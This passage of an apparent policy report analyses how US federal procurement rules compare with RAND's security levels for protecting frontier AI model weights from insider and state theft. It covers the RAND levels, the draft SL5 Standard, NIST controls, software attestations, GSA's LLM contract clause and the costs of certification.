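Banks argues that the department depends on companies whose employees could do it serious harm. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* describes his letter to Hegseth and the White House budget director, which warned that an insider could steal weights, reveal how the military uses a model, or insert a backdoor into a system used by American forces. He cited a former Google engineer's January conviction for economic espionage. That case supports his concern about insiders, but it involved confidential information about Google's AI technology, and the article doesn't mention stolen weights.

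Banks accepted that the leading companies already have security programs but argued that they can't deal with a threat of this size alone. In his letter, he asked the department to find out which assets the companies consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. The letter did not identify any new case of espionage at the companies that made the May agreements. Gillibrand told Vincent that the department was deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The bill's supporters can also point out that it would use the department's existing purchasing power without waiting for broader AI legislation.

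Industry's sharpest objections concern other contract conditions, but some would also apply here. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposed a Senate proposal to restrict share buybacks and dividends by defense contractors, arguing that such "punitive strings" would discourage commercial companies from working with the department and could make some leave. An AI developer could make the same argument against a security clause that applied to its whole research operation, especially if defense work brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue. The argument is weaker against S. 5601, since a company that already knows who can copy its weights could report this fairly cheaply.

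The Chamber also asked Congress to renew through 2035 a 2015 law on voluntary sharing of information about cyberthreats. It argued that this sharing helps defenders respond quickly and makes attacks more expensive. Developers might therefore prefer to exchange warnings with the government this way than to certify their own weaknesses every 90 days. Voluntary sharing is probably enough when a company wants help against an attacker. It is less likely to work when the company would have to admit that its own carelessness let the weights leak, because it could then lose a contract.

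## How the federal control catalog compares with the weight security levels

FedRAMP, IL6 and CMMC all draw on the federal control catalog, NIST SP 800-53, and the framework under Section 1513 probably will too. Whether any of these programs could stop a thief from copying weights therefore depends on which controls the buyer selects and how strictly it sets them. RAND's security levels can help in judging this, but they measure something different from the federal baselines.

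### Harm to the customer and strength of the attacker

A federal baseline depends on how much a system's failure would harm the agency, while a RAND level depends on which attackers the developer wants to stop, so one can be high and the other low for the same system. The chatbot that edits public leaflets may need only the Low baseline, even if its model warrants SL4. A system that dispatches ambulances could need the High baseline because an outage would cost lives, though few spies would want a copy of its software. Backup sites and emergency power would be worth funding for the dispatch system, but they wouldn't stop anyone from copying weights.

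According to RAND, general security frameworks have moved from fixed levels toward letting each organization define its own needs. This makes the frameworks easier to adapt, but organizations can reach very different conclusions about what robust security requires. RAND instead named concrete measures, accepting the risk that a fixed list might distract a company from its own weak points.

Comparing lists of controls isn't enough, because the catalog leaves blanks for each organization to fill in. Control AC-3(2), for example, requires two people to approve certain commands, and each organization decides which commands those are. Marlow could apply the rule only to deleting backups. An assessor would correctly find the control in place, but any of Marlow's 300 researchers could still copy the weights without a second person's approval. If Marlow applied the rule to every copy of the weights,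 the control would be one of its best defenses against a dishonest employee.

### What RAND expects at SL3, SL4 and SL5

At SL3, a developer mainly reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. It keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make copies of their own. Even authorized staff have to work through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three such interfaces:

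- a set of reviewed functions that run or fine-tune the model without revealing its weights
- a server where researchers can run any code, but whose total output each year is less than about 1 percent of the size of the weights
- an isolated network where researchers can work freely, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave

RAND would let at most 100 people use the server with limited output, 50 use the isolated network and 20 make copies. It would require background checks for everyone in the company and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. The security team would have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is greater.

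At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The weights sit in a physically separate installation, and every outside connection passes through specialized hardware that handles only simple requests, such as running the model. Where the technology is available, the developer uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. Changes to the code that guards the weights wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues can block them. The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with state-level hacking groups. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service couldn't meet the SL4 storage rules, though a more specialized one might.

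At SL5, the developer can keep the weights on a completely isolated network or in a tamperproof device that runs and fine-tunes the model but cannot output the weights. RAND said that such devices still had to be developed. Nobody, however senior, has unsupervised access to the installation.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested limit on output | Under 1% of the weights a year, for one of the permitted interfaces | About 5% of the weights a year, across all network connections | 50 gigabytes a month, if the developer uses an isolated network |
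| Independent layers of defense | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Federal standard included | NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 | FedRAMP High | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

An independent layer is one the security team believes would hold even if all the others failed. RAND asks only for controls comparable to FedRAMP High, so a developer could meet that item without seeking certification.

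### Output limits in numbers

A limit on output works because weights are large and most useful answers are small. A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so a thief copying it at one megabit per second would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At one gigabit per second, the theft would take just over two hours.

But the thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that he could keep only 4 bits of each weight and still have a model that performs well. If Marlow stores its weights at 16 bits each, this reduces the terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which would take 23 days to transfer at one megabit per second. Part of a model might also be dangerous. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

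| Limit on a 1-terabyte model | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a 100-gigabyte version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (SL3 option) | 100 years | 10 years |

The SL4 limit comes to about 12,700 bits per second for this model, roughly one-eightieth of a megabit per second. This limit still applies to network connections at SL5 because the levels are cumulative. RAND's SL5 figure of 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year, is higher, but it also covers disks and documents, and several people must review everything that leaves.

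Legitimate users have to share the same narrow connection. At 12,700 bits per second, it could carry about 260 words of uncompressed text each second. If the model wrote 20 words a second for each user, only 13 people could use it at once. That limit might suit a research cluster, but it would make a popular chatbot unusable, including one bought by a large department. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

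A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk in their pocket, so RAND combines it with guards and bans on devices. It can't protect the methods a developer uses to build its models either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of these methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting it.

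### The draft SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues have restated part of RAND's top level, SL5, in the terms of the federal catalog. They published version 0.1 of their SL5 Standard in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded a year earlier. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center companies. The people acknowledged in the standard include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

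The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge. It can work for years, spend up to $1 billion on the operation, and use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. A billion dollars is several times the training costs that RAND cited in 2024, so an attack on this scale would make sense only if the model were worth much more than it cost to train, or if the attacker couldn't build one like it. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a developer would get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it.

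Under the draft, the developer trains, studies and internally uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" contain the systems that need direct access to the weights. Researchers can write and test code on the rest of that network, but they can't work interactively inside an enclave. Code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there.

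Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to another enclave. To move more data than the enclave's output limit allows, Marlow would have to carry it out on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several data centers. They speculate that sites could exchange disks daily during some types of training.

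The draft doesn't specify an output limit. Developers would set one based on the model's size and the attacker they expect, and enforce it in hardware so that it holds even if nobody notices a theft. To leave room for useful work, they could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarize results before sending them out. The approach fails if researchers need outputs nearly as large as the weights, in which case the draft calls for other controls.

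An SL5 network couldn't serve customers over the internet. If Marlow also sold one of its protected models through a government cloud, that copy would sit outside the enclaves, and a thief could target it instead. The draft is therefore most useful for models that a developer hasn't released, and a FedRAMP assessment doesn't cover those models.

Version 0.1 is also only a partial overlay, covering measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The full overlay would build on IL6, but Thiergart and colleagues left the detailed mapping between the two for later versions. A company that met every requirement in the current draft would still need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

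### The same measures in the catalog

Each measure below has a counterpart in the federal catalog, but FedRAMP or IL6 requires a control only if a baseline or overlay selects it. The control numbers identify existing language a buyer could use to ask for each measure. An accelerator is a chip that trains or runs AI models, and attestation is the chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and the software it is running.

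| Measure | Federal control | Place in RAND's scale | What the draft SL5 Standard adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | AC-3(2) | SL3 | Applies to operations on weights, with at least one specially vetted custodian taking part |
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | SC-7(10) | SL3 as an option, SL4 for all connections | A hardware limit on everything leaving an enclave |
| Allow-listed code | CM-7(5) | SL4 | Only tested and signed code in enclaves |
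| Accelerator attestation | IA-3, SI-7(9) | SL4 has a related measure, confidential computing | Chips prove their identity and state before they receive sensitive data |
| Shielding against emissions | PE-19(1) | Basic at SL4, stronger at SL5 | Shielded rooms, and shielded racks for enclave systems that process protected models |
| Staff vetting | PS-3 | SL3 | Five sensitivity levels, with interviews for the top two |
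| Supply-chain testing | SR-5(2), SR-10 | Supplier reviews at SL2, hardware audits at SL4 | Tests on a sample of accelerators, and physical inspection of critical hardware |
| Isolation from outside networks | SC-7, SC-7(21) | An option at SL3 and SL5 | An isolated network with further isolated enclaves inside it |

The federal wording is often much more general than the draft's. SC-7(10), for example, requires an organization to prevent information from leaking out and to test whether any can. In its discussion of the control, NIST suggests methods such as monitoring traffic and disconnecting unneeded links. A vendor could meet the requirement with software that looks for suspicious transfers. The draft adds a physical limit because a skilled intruder might fool that software.

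Existing federal requirements come closest to the weight security levels on staff screening and isolation. FedRAMP requires staff screening even in Class B, and IL6 requires cleared US citizens and a closed environment. A private developer can't grant government clearances, so the draft substitutes a long disclosure form modeled on the government's own, which the company checks against sources private employers can lawfully use. The company rescreens staff at the highest sensitivity level every 13 months, less often than RAND's six-month interval at SL3, but also monitors them intensively between screenings.

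IL6 partly covers accelerator attestation. According to Thiergart and colleagues, its national security baseline requires a check that each component has started up with its proper software, if the component supports such a check. An AI chip without that feature could fall outside the requirement. Even current chips with security features have gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to help isolate their memory, and commercial security designs generally don't cover attackers who can physically open the hardware. Chipmakers have to build in stronger protection years before a chip goes on sale, so a buyer can't get it by adding a clause to this year's contract.

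STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department checklist, bases protection against electromagnetic eavesdropping on a site's location and the classification of its information. It calls for considering such protection at all sites outside the continental United States but only some within it, so a cloud region in Virginia might not need shielding. The draft SL5 Standard requires shielding wherever staff or machines can reach protected models. For enclave racks, it calls for a 100-decibel reduction in emissions, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion, though its authors haven't decided whether racks need that much.

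Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private vetting can stop a determined intelligence service, or whether any long-distance link between sites can be safe enough, even with encryption devices from two different suppliers. They say that no available method reliably detects training data that a sophisticated attacker has altered to sabotage a model.

They also ask who should certify the buildings, and question whether certification by the company's own security chief or site manager, as the draft allows, provides meaningful assurance. A government buyer could help by sending its own accreditors, as it does for rooms that hold classified information. Marlow couldn't easily buy that service elsewhere, so the offer might make it more willing to accept the other conditions.

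### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is writing its own AI overlays for the same catalog. It began the project in 2025 as COSAiS and renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026 to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence". Four of the five proposed overlays are for organizations that use generative models, predictive models, single agents or groups of agents. The fifth is for developers.

The developer overlay would matter most for weight security. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says the overlay would connect the catalog's controls to two documents for AI developers. One describes secure software development for generative AI and identifies the parts of a model that are critical to security. The other, still a draft, covers preventing the misuse of powerful models. The overlay could give contracting officers a ready-made, NIST-backed list of controls for a research cluster.

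Progress has been slow. NIST aimed to release the first public draft of any overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, calling it a discussion draft. At the start of December 2026, the project's page still listed the developer overlay as a proposed use case, with no draft.

The existing outline also starts from a modest level of protection. NIST (2026) assumes that the AI system has a Moderate impact and that the organization has already implemented the Moderate baseline. This is reasonable for a company that uses AI to sort job applications. If NIST made the same assumption for developers, the overlay would start well below IL6, and a department worried about foreign intelligence services would need to add a great deal to it.

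### Which level FedRAMP High would reach

A system that met only the FedRAMP High requirements would probably reach about SL2, with some features of SL3. Multi-factor authentication, encryption, staff screening, penetration tests and prompt repairs should stop most opportunistic attackers and somewhat hinder a criminal gang if the vendor carries them out well.

Insider risk is the main reason not to place FedRAMP High higher on RAND's scale. FedRAMP requires vendors to give people only the access they need, but Marlow could decide that all 300 researchers need to copy the weights. To meet RAND's SL3, Marlow would have to replace most of that access with restricted interfaces. FedRAMP High also doesn't by itself provide the specialized hardware and strict output limits that RAND expects at SL4.

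The talk *Security* put most frontier developers at about the end of SL2, and RAND wrote in 2026 that most of them may already follow the practices in the lower levels of its newer scale. If these assessments and the estimate above are right, purchase requirements that extend FedRAMP High to developers' research clusters might bring better documentation and outside checks, but not much more protection against a foreign state. Such requirements would help more at a developer that had neglected basic security.

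There are good reasons to distrust any conversion between federal controls and RAND's security levels. RAND describes each benchmark as an estimate of the minimum for its level, so meeting one isn't enough to reach that level. Its listing of FedRAMP High under SL4 is therefore only a weak reason to think an SL2 rating is too low. A stronger objection is that RAND meant the benchmarks only as rough calibration, and a skilled team might get the same protection by other means. Vendors also now choose most of their own settings, so an experienced cloud company could comfortably exceed SL2 while a new vendor with the same certificate might fall short.

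The estimate also applies only to the certified service, and it relies on RAND's 2024 judgments of what each class of attacker could do. AI models have since become better at finding software flaws, so a criminal gang may now be able to carry out attacks that once required a state. A system that met SL3 in 2024 may therefore no longer meet it.

A department that wants SL3 protection for weights would therefore do better to ask for specific measures than for a certificate. It could put AC-3(2) in the contract and specify that two people must approve every copy of the weights. It could also add SC-7(10) with a maximum output rate, limit the number of people with direct access, and have an outside team try to steal a harmless file of the same size. Marlow and the department could then negotiate whether 20 or 50 people need access, which would be more useful than negotiating which baseline applies.

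## Software attestations and supply-chain clauses

If a contract required two people at Marlow to approve every copy of the weights, the department would need a way to know that they had. The cheapest way is an attestation, a vendor's signed statement about how it builds or protects its product. FedRAMP certification usually depends on tests by an independent assessor, but an attestation can rest entirely on the vendor's word. Until January 2026, federal policy required vendors to provide attestations about the places where they develop software, and cloud certification mostly doesn't cover those places.

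### From SolarWinds to the common form

In 2020 the government learned that intruders had broken into the systems SolarWinds used to build its network management software and hidden malicious code in an update. SolarWinds signed the update and sent it to thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Checking the signature wouldn't have revealed the tampering because the signature was genuine. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the government's attestation form to this attack and several smaller ones.

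President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to identify good practices for secure software development and OMB to make agencies follow them. NIST collected the practices in its Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218. In September 2022, OMB's memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to get a self-attestation from the producer before using certain third-party software. In June 2023, a second memorandum, M-23-16, extended the deadlines.

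CISA published the common form for these statements in March 2024. The vendor's chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign it. A vendor that couldn't truthfully attest to every practice could explain which ones were missing and how it would fix that. It could also submit an assessment by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor instead of its own statement.

In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to prepare contract terms requiring vendors to submit attestations in machine-readable form, with supporting evidence for CISA to check. This would have made the attestations more reliable. President Trump removed those instructions in June 2025, before they had produced a contract clause.

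### What remains mandatory

OMB withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026. OMB director Russell Vought wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) that the earlier policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected insecure hardware.

The two remaining duties fall on agencies, which must each keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match their own risks and mission. Agencies may still use the common form or require vendors to supply a list of software components on request, but OMB no longer requires either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes this as a shift away from a standardized, government-wide approach.

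Marlow could therefore sell to one department that wants the form, another that has written its own questions and a third that asks for nothing. A department that worries about model weights can ask how many people are able to copy them, a question that was never on the common form. But a department that wants a model quickly can leave the subject out. Marlow has less reason to improve security on its research cluster for one customer than it would if every agency required it.

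OMB's criticism is partly fair, since a company can sign a form without fixing anything. But the policy did make a senior person responsible for what the form said, and false statements could lead to criminal charges or liability under the False Claims Act.

### The form applied to a training cluster

The common form covered the environments where a vendor develops and builds its software. If Marlow built the product partly on its research cluster, the form's statements applied to that cluster. Under FedRAMP's scope rule, by contrast, an assessor has to argue that tampering at the cluster would probably affect the department's data.

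It is less certain whether training a model counts as building software. M-22-18 covered cloud-based applications, including chatbot services, and Marlow's chatbot depended on the model that Marlow trained for it. But the form referred to code and components, never to weights or training data. NIST later wrote a separate profile for AI, which suggests that the original framework didn't cover training clearly enough. A cautious lawyer would probably still have told Marlow's chief executive to check the cluster before signing.

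The table assumes that training does count.

| Practice on the common form | Application to the training cluster | Effect on theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate and protect each development and build environment | Applies | Makes it harder to reach the cluster from the office network |
| Log, monitor and audit the trust relationships that control access | Applies | Could reveal accounts that no longer need access |
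| Enforce multi-factor authentication and conditional access | Applies | Makes a stolen password less useful |
| Document and minimize risky software in these environments | Applies | Leaves an intruder fewer ways in |
| Encrypt sensitive data, as far as practicable and based on risk | Arguably applies to weights, though the form's example is credentials | Protects stolen disks, but not against authorized users |
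| Monitor operations and respond to incidents | Applies | Could catch a large transfer |
| Maintain trusted source-code supply chains | Applies to training code and libraries | Mainly prevents tampering |
| Keep records of where code and components came from | Applies to training code and libraries | Mainly prevents tampering |
| Check for vulnerabilities and run a disclosure program | Applies to the product's code | Indirect |

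The form therefore covered the place where the weights were kept more clearly than any certification program did, but it required little there. Marlow could have signed every statement truthfully while 300 researchers could still copy the weights. The practices on the form would stop some careless or opportunistic thieves, but they didn't limit output or require a second person to approve copies.

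Marlow could also have limited what it promised. A company could use the form to attest for all of its software, a product line or a single product. If Marlow had signed only for its government chatbot, the statement wouldn't have covered a cluster used only to train unreleased models.

### NIST's profile for generative AI

In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, which adapts its framework for AI developers. It adds the task of protecting model weights from unauthorized access and modification, which was in neither the original framework nor the common form.

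NIST's profile recommends keeping weights separate from training data, giving people only the access they need, and continuously monitoring the weights for changes. For closed models, it also recommends monitoring whether the weights remain confidential. It suggests further measures in proportion to the risk, including encryption, approval by more than one person, and networks with no outside connection. Several of these resemble RAND's measures for SL3 and above, and they apply while a developer is building the model.

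But NIST sets no numbers, so the profile gives the developer as much discretion as the federal control catalog does. Marlow could decide that its risk justified encryption but not a second approval, and still say it followed the profile.

No federal buyer appears to require the AI profile, SP 800-218A. OMB's 2026 memorandum lists the original framework "and associated appendices" among its optional references but doesn't name the profile. An agency could still attach the profile's task on weights to the common form and have Marlow's chief executive sign both. Adding the requirement would take little effort, but the agency would need outside testers to verify what the executive signed.

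### Component lists for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that a customer can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. A version for AI can also record a product's base model, training data and required libraries. Two common formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for AI models.

OMB lets agencies ask for software bills of materials by contract but doesn't mention a separate AI version. It tells agencies that want a bill of materials for a cloud platform to specify the "runtime production environment", meaning the systems that run the live service. That bill might list Marlow's model, but it wouldn't describe the cluster where Marlow trained it.

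These lists are more useful against tampering than against theft. If Marlow's list included a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, the department could check that it had received the right file. To prevent theft, the department would want to know where every copy of that file is and who can read it. A bill of materials describes what is in a product, so it wouldn't include the copy on Marlow's unlisted test server.

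### GSA's clause for large language models

On 28 September 2026, GSA issued a mandatory clause, 552.239-7001, for contracts involving large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind most chatbots. The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes as policy that lasts until the agency withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

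The clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and government data will go into or come out of the model. It is automatically deleted from the contract if the contractor uses an LLM only for internal work, or if the LLM is incidental to the product. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause covers new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

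The main duties concern data. Contractors must keep government data at agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing. They must separate it from other customers' data and can't train models on it without express permission. The protection also covers some records of how agencies use a model. GSA added a definition for records that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

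The clause also sets deadlines for telling the government about changes and problems. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop give these:

- 30 days before a material change, such as adding or replacing a model
- five business days after a model's provider announces that it will retire the model
- seven days for a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or performance
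- 72 hours after learning of a material violation of the clause
- 72 hours after discovering an incident that affects the contract's LLM and may affect government data, with daily updates until the contractor resolves it

The 30-day notice gives a department time to ask how Marlow trained and stored a new model before agreeing to use it, but the published summaries of the clause don't suggest that Marlow would have to answer.

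Contractors must also make their best efforts to vet subcontractors that help design, develop, deploy or operate the model, and pass the relevant duties on to those that handle government data.

### From the June draft to the final text

GSA's first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was published in March 2026. It would have required contracting officers to put the clause in every contract for AI capabilities, and would have banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities. GSA dropped the ban in its second draft, in June, and narrowed the clause again before issuing it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the June draft with the final clause.

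| | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | An LLM will process government data | The government is buying an LLM product, and its data goes into or comes out of the model |
| Which suppliers it reaches | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, by role | Suppliers that do certain AI tasks and handle government data |
| Incidents to report | Any that affect contractors or third parties handling government data | Those that affect the contract's LLM and may affect government data |
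| Reports already made under FedRAMP | No credit | Can satisfy the duty if they contain much the same information and also go to the contracting officer |

The change in the second row matters most for weights. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that the June draft's requirements would reach companies throughout the LLM supply chain, even those with no government contract of their own. If Marlow sells only through Amazon's cloud and can't see what customers type, the June draft would have given it duties as the model's developer. The final clause probably gives it none, because it handles no government data.

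Even the June draft was about safeguarding data, so it wouldn't by itself have made Marlow secure its research cluster. But it would have put the developer under federal terms, and GSA could have added a condition on weights to those terms later.

### The one duty that mentions weights

According to Legal 500, when a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it customized for the government, "including fine-tuned model weights", unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. The contractor must also delete any backups of this material and document the deletion.

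This leaves fewer copies for a thief to steal. If Marlow tuned a whole model on a department's case files, a forgotten backup of that copy could otherwise sit on a server for years. If Marlow stored the changes in a small adapter file instead, it might have to delete only the adapter. In either case, the original model would remain on the research cluster, with whatever protection Marlow had chosen for it.

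Tuned weights may also count as government data while the contract lasts, much as they can under FedRAMP's scope rule and the Defense Department's safeguarding clause. Marlow would then have to store them in an approved location.

If someone stole the original weights from Marlow's research cluster, the duty to report incidents probably wouldn't apply, because the final clause, like FedRAMP's reporting rule, requires a report only if an incident may affect the government's data. Marlow could hardly deny that the theft affected a model used under the contract, since the stolen file would be identical to the one in the government service, but that alone doesn't require a report.

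The terms on foreign influence are slightly more relevant to espionage. Contractors must maximize their use of systems that are developed and run in the United States and protected against foreign government control. They must also disclose whether a foreign government had the model modified. By control, GSA probably meant ownership, law and official pressure, though a contracting officer might argue that a foreign intelligence service with access to Marlow's training systems also has a kind of control over the model.

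GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) announced a separate supply-chain provision and clause with a more general purpose, which formalize requirements the agency already had. Supply-chain rules can also exclude a supplier altogether, as the designation of Anthropic did, but excluding one company does not improve how the others store their model weights.

### Vendors' objections

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, and companies disagreed about who the duties should apply to. BSA, a software trade association, wanted to limit the clause to LLM developers because companies that only provide a service built on someone else's model would probably be unable to comply. PSC, which represents government services contractors, called the draft's duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC 2026). Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may have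 no contract with the company that sells it to the government and may not know about the sale.

GSA addressed much of this criticism by tying suppliers' duties to government data. It also exempted fully open models and other open-source components from the requirement to accept the foreign-control terms, but it did not exempt models whose developers publish only the weights.

The clause still overrides a vendor's ordinary commercial terms, and Mondaq expects industry to keep objecting to that. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thinks several parts could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had worked to reduce duplicate compliance burdens and make the clause more workable commercially.

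Over two rounds of comments, much of the argument between vendors and officials was about political neutrality, ownership and data rights. Earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", and the headline of Will's article quotes a law professor's relief that GSA had removed most of that language. The security of the developer's own weights barely came up in the published disputes.

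Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, said "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop. This principle is sensible for protecting an agency's files, because a company that never sees them can't leak them. But it is the wrong principle for protecting model weights, because the company that trained the model keeps the original copy whether or not it handles the government's data.

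## What authorization costs in money and time

Vendors often object to the cost of security conditions, and a government that wants their products may weaken the conditions in response. The fifth premise fails if the cost drives developers away or leads the government to exempt them. Official figures for the US schemes are scarce and partly out of date, but they suggest that certification is a heavy burden for a startup and a trivial expense for a frontier developer.

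### FedRAMP under the older path

The most detailed cost breakdown is ten years old. Matt Goodrich, then FedRAMP's director, asked four vendors what they had spent. Federal Times (2016) gives his overall figure as $2.25 million: $1.1 million for engineering, $400,000 for documentation, $500,000 for the assessor, and $250,000 for reviews and the changes they required. Monitoring then cost another $1 million a year. The four vendors all owned their infrastructure, and their initial costs ranged from just under $500,000 to just over $4 million, according to FedScoop.

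The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, collected newer estimates for its report *Cloud Security* (2024). It sent questionnaires to 13 vendors, and eight estimated their costs for 2020 to 2022. Their estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled $12.4 million, or about $1.6 million per vendor.

Much of this range comes from differences in what the vendors counted. One reported $367,000 but included only the assessor's fee. A small business reported $3 million, which also covered staff, contractors and infrastructure upgrades. Four of the eight left out labor and contractors, so the higher figures are probably closer to the full cost.

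Sponsoring agencies also pay for authorization, with estimates ranging from $12,000 to $706,000 per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) estimated an average of $380,000 across 27 services. These costs help explain why vendors found it hard to get a sponsor.

At the start of fiscal 2025, a new vendor that found a sponsor could expect the whole authorization process to take two to three years, according to FedRAMP (2025). The final review alone took more than a year. By September 2025, FedRAMP had cut that review to under 30 days, but vendors still spend months preparing, finding a sponsor and completing the assessment.

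### FedRAMP under 20x

FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Type* calls 20x the "fastest, cheapest, and best way" to bring an existing commercial service to the government, but gives no price. FedRAMP must by law review assessment costs regularly, and in January 2026 it proposed to collect them because it had "no insight" into what vendors pay. It dropped the plan a month later. FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) explains that companies considered the figures proprietary and some commenters expected companies to falsify them.

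The software vendor Platform28 puts the cost of 20x at $145,000 to $360,000, compared with $500,000 to more than $2 million under Rev5. Nobody appears to have verified these numbers, so they are only a rough guide.

The evidence on time is better than the evidence on money. FedRAMP began accepting packages for its first 20x pilot on 30 May 2025 and granted the first approvals in late July, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The second pilot, at the Moderate level, opened on 18 November and produced its first approvals about three and a half months later, on 6 March 2026. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) reports that those first vendors had already passed the earlier pilot and that each got five to six hours with FedRAMP's leadership before submitting, so an ordinary applicant may take longer. The pilot dates also leave out much of the vendor's preparation, so comparing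 two months under 20x with two to three years under the older path would be misleading.

### The defense schemes

In its 2024 rule for CMMC, the Defense Department estimated that a certified Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. For a self-assessment, which contracts can still require during the suspension, the estimates were about $37,000 and $49,000. The department calculated these estimates by multiplying assumed hours by hourly rates. It left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors that handle CUI already had to meet them.

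That omission may explain why the official estimates look modest even though the department's own chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, says CMMC was hitting small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard" (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). A company that has neglected its security has to pay for years of repairs as well as for the assessor.

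There doesn't seem to be an official cost or typical duration for a defense impact-level authorization. IL4 or IL5 should cost more than FedRAMP High alone, because the department adds its own controls. IL6 also requires a cleared facility. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance gives some idea of how long that can take, although IL6 only goes up to Secret.

| Scheme | Initial cost | Later cost | Time |
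|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Rev5 | $300,000 to $3.7 million (vendors' estimates to GAO) | About $1 million a year (2016) | 2 to 3 years in late 2024, with a much shorter final review since |
| FedRAMP 20x | No official figure | No official figure | About 2 to 4 months from the opening of each pilot to its first approvals |
| CMMC Level 2, certified | $105,000 to $118,000 for three years, without the controls | Included | No official figure |
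| IL4 to IL6 | No official figure | No official figure | No official figure |

### The same bill for a startup and a frontier developer

Suppose a startup with $5 million in yearly sales wants to sell its AI service to a federal department. The table compares this startup with a frontier developer with yearly revenue of $67.2 billion, Anthropic's annualized rate in the third quarter of 2026.

| Expense | Share of the startup's sales | Share of the frontier developer's revenue |
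|---|---|---|
| $300,000, GAO's lowest estimate | 6% | 0.0004% |
| $2.25 million, the 2016 figure | 45% | 0.003% |
| $3.7 million, GAO's highest estimate | 74% | 0.006% |
| $1 million a year for monitoring | 20% | 0.0015% |

The frontier developer earns $2.25 million in about 18 minutes. It would pay more than the startup because its service is larger and more complicated, but even $50 million would be less than 0.1 percent of its annual revenue.

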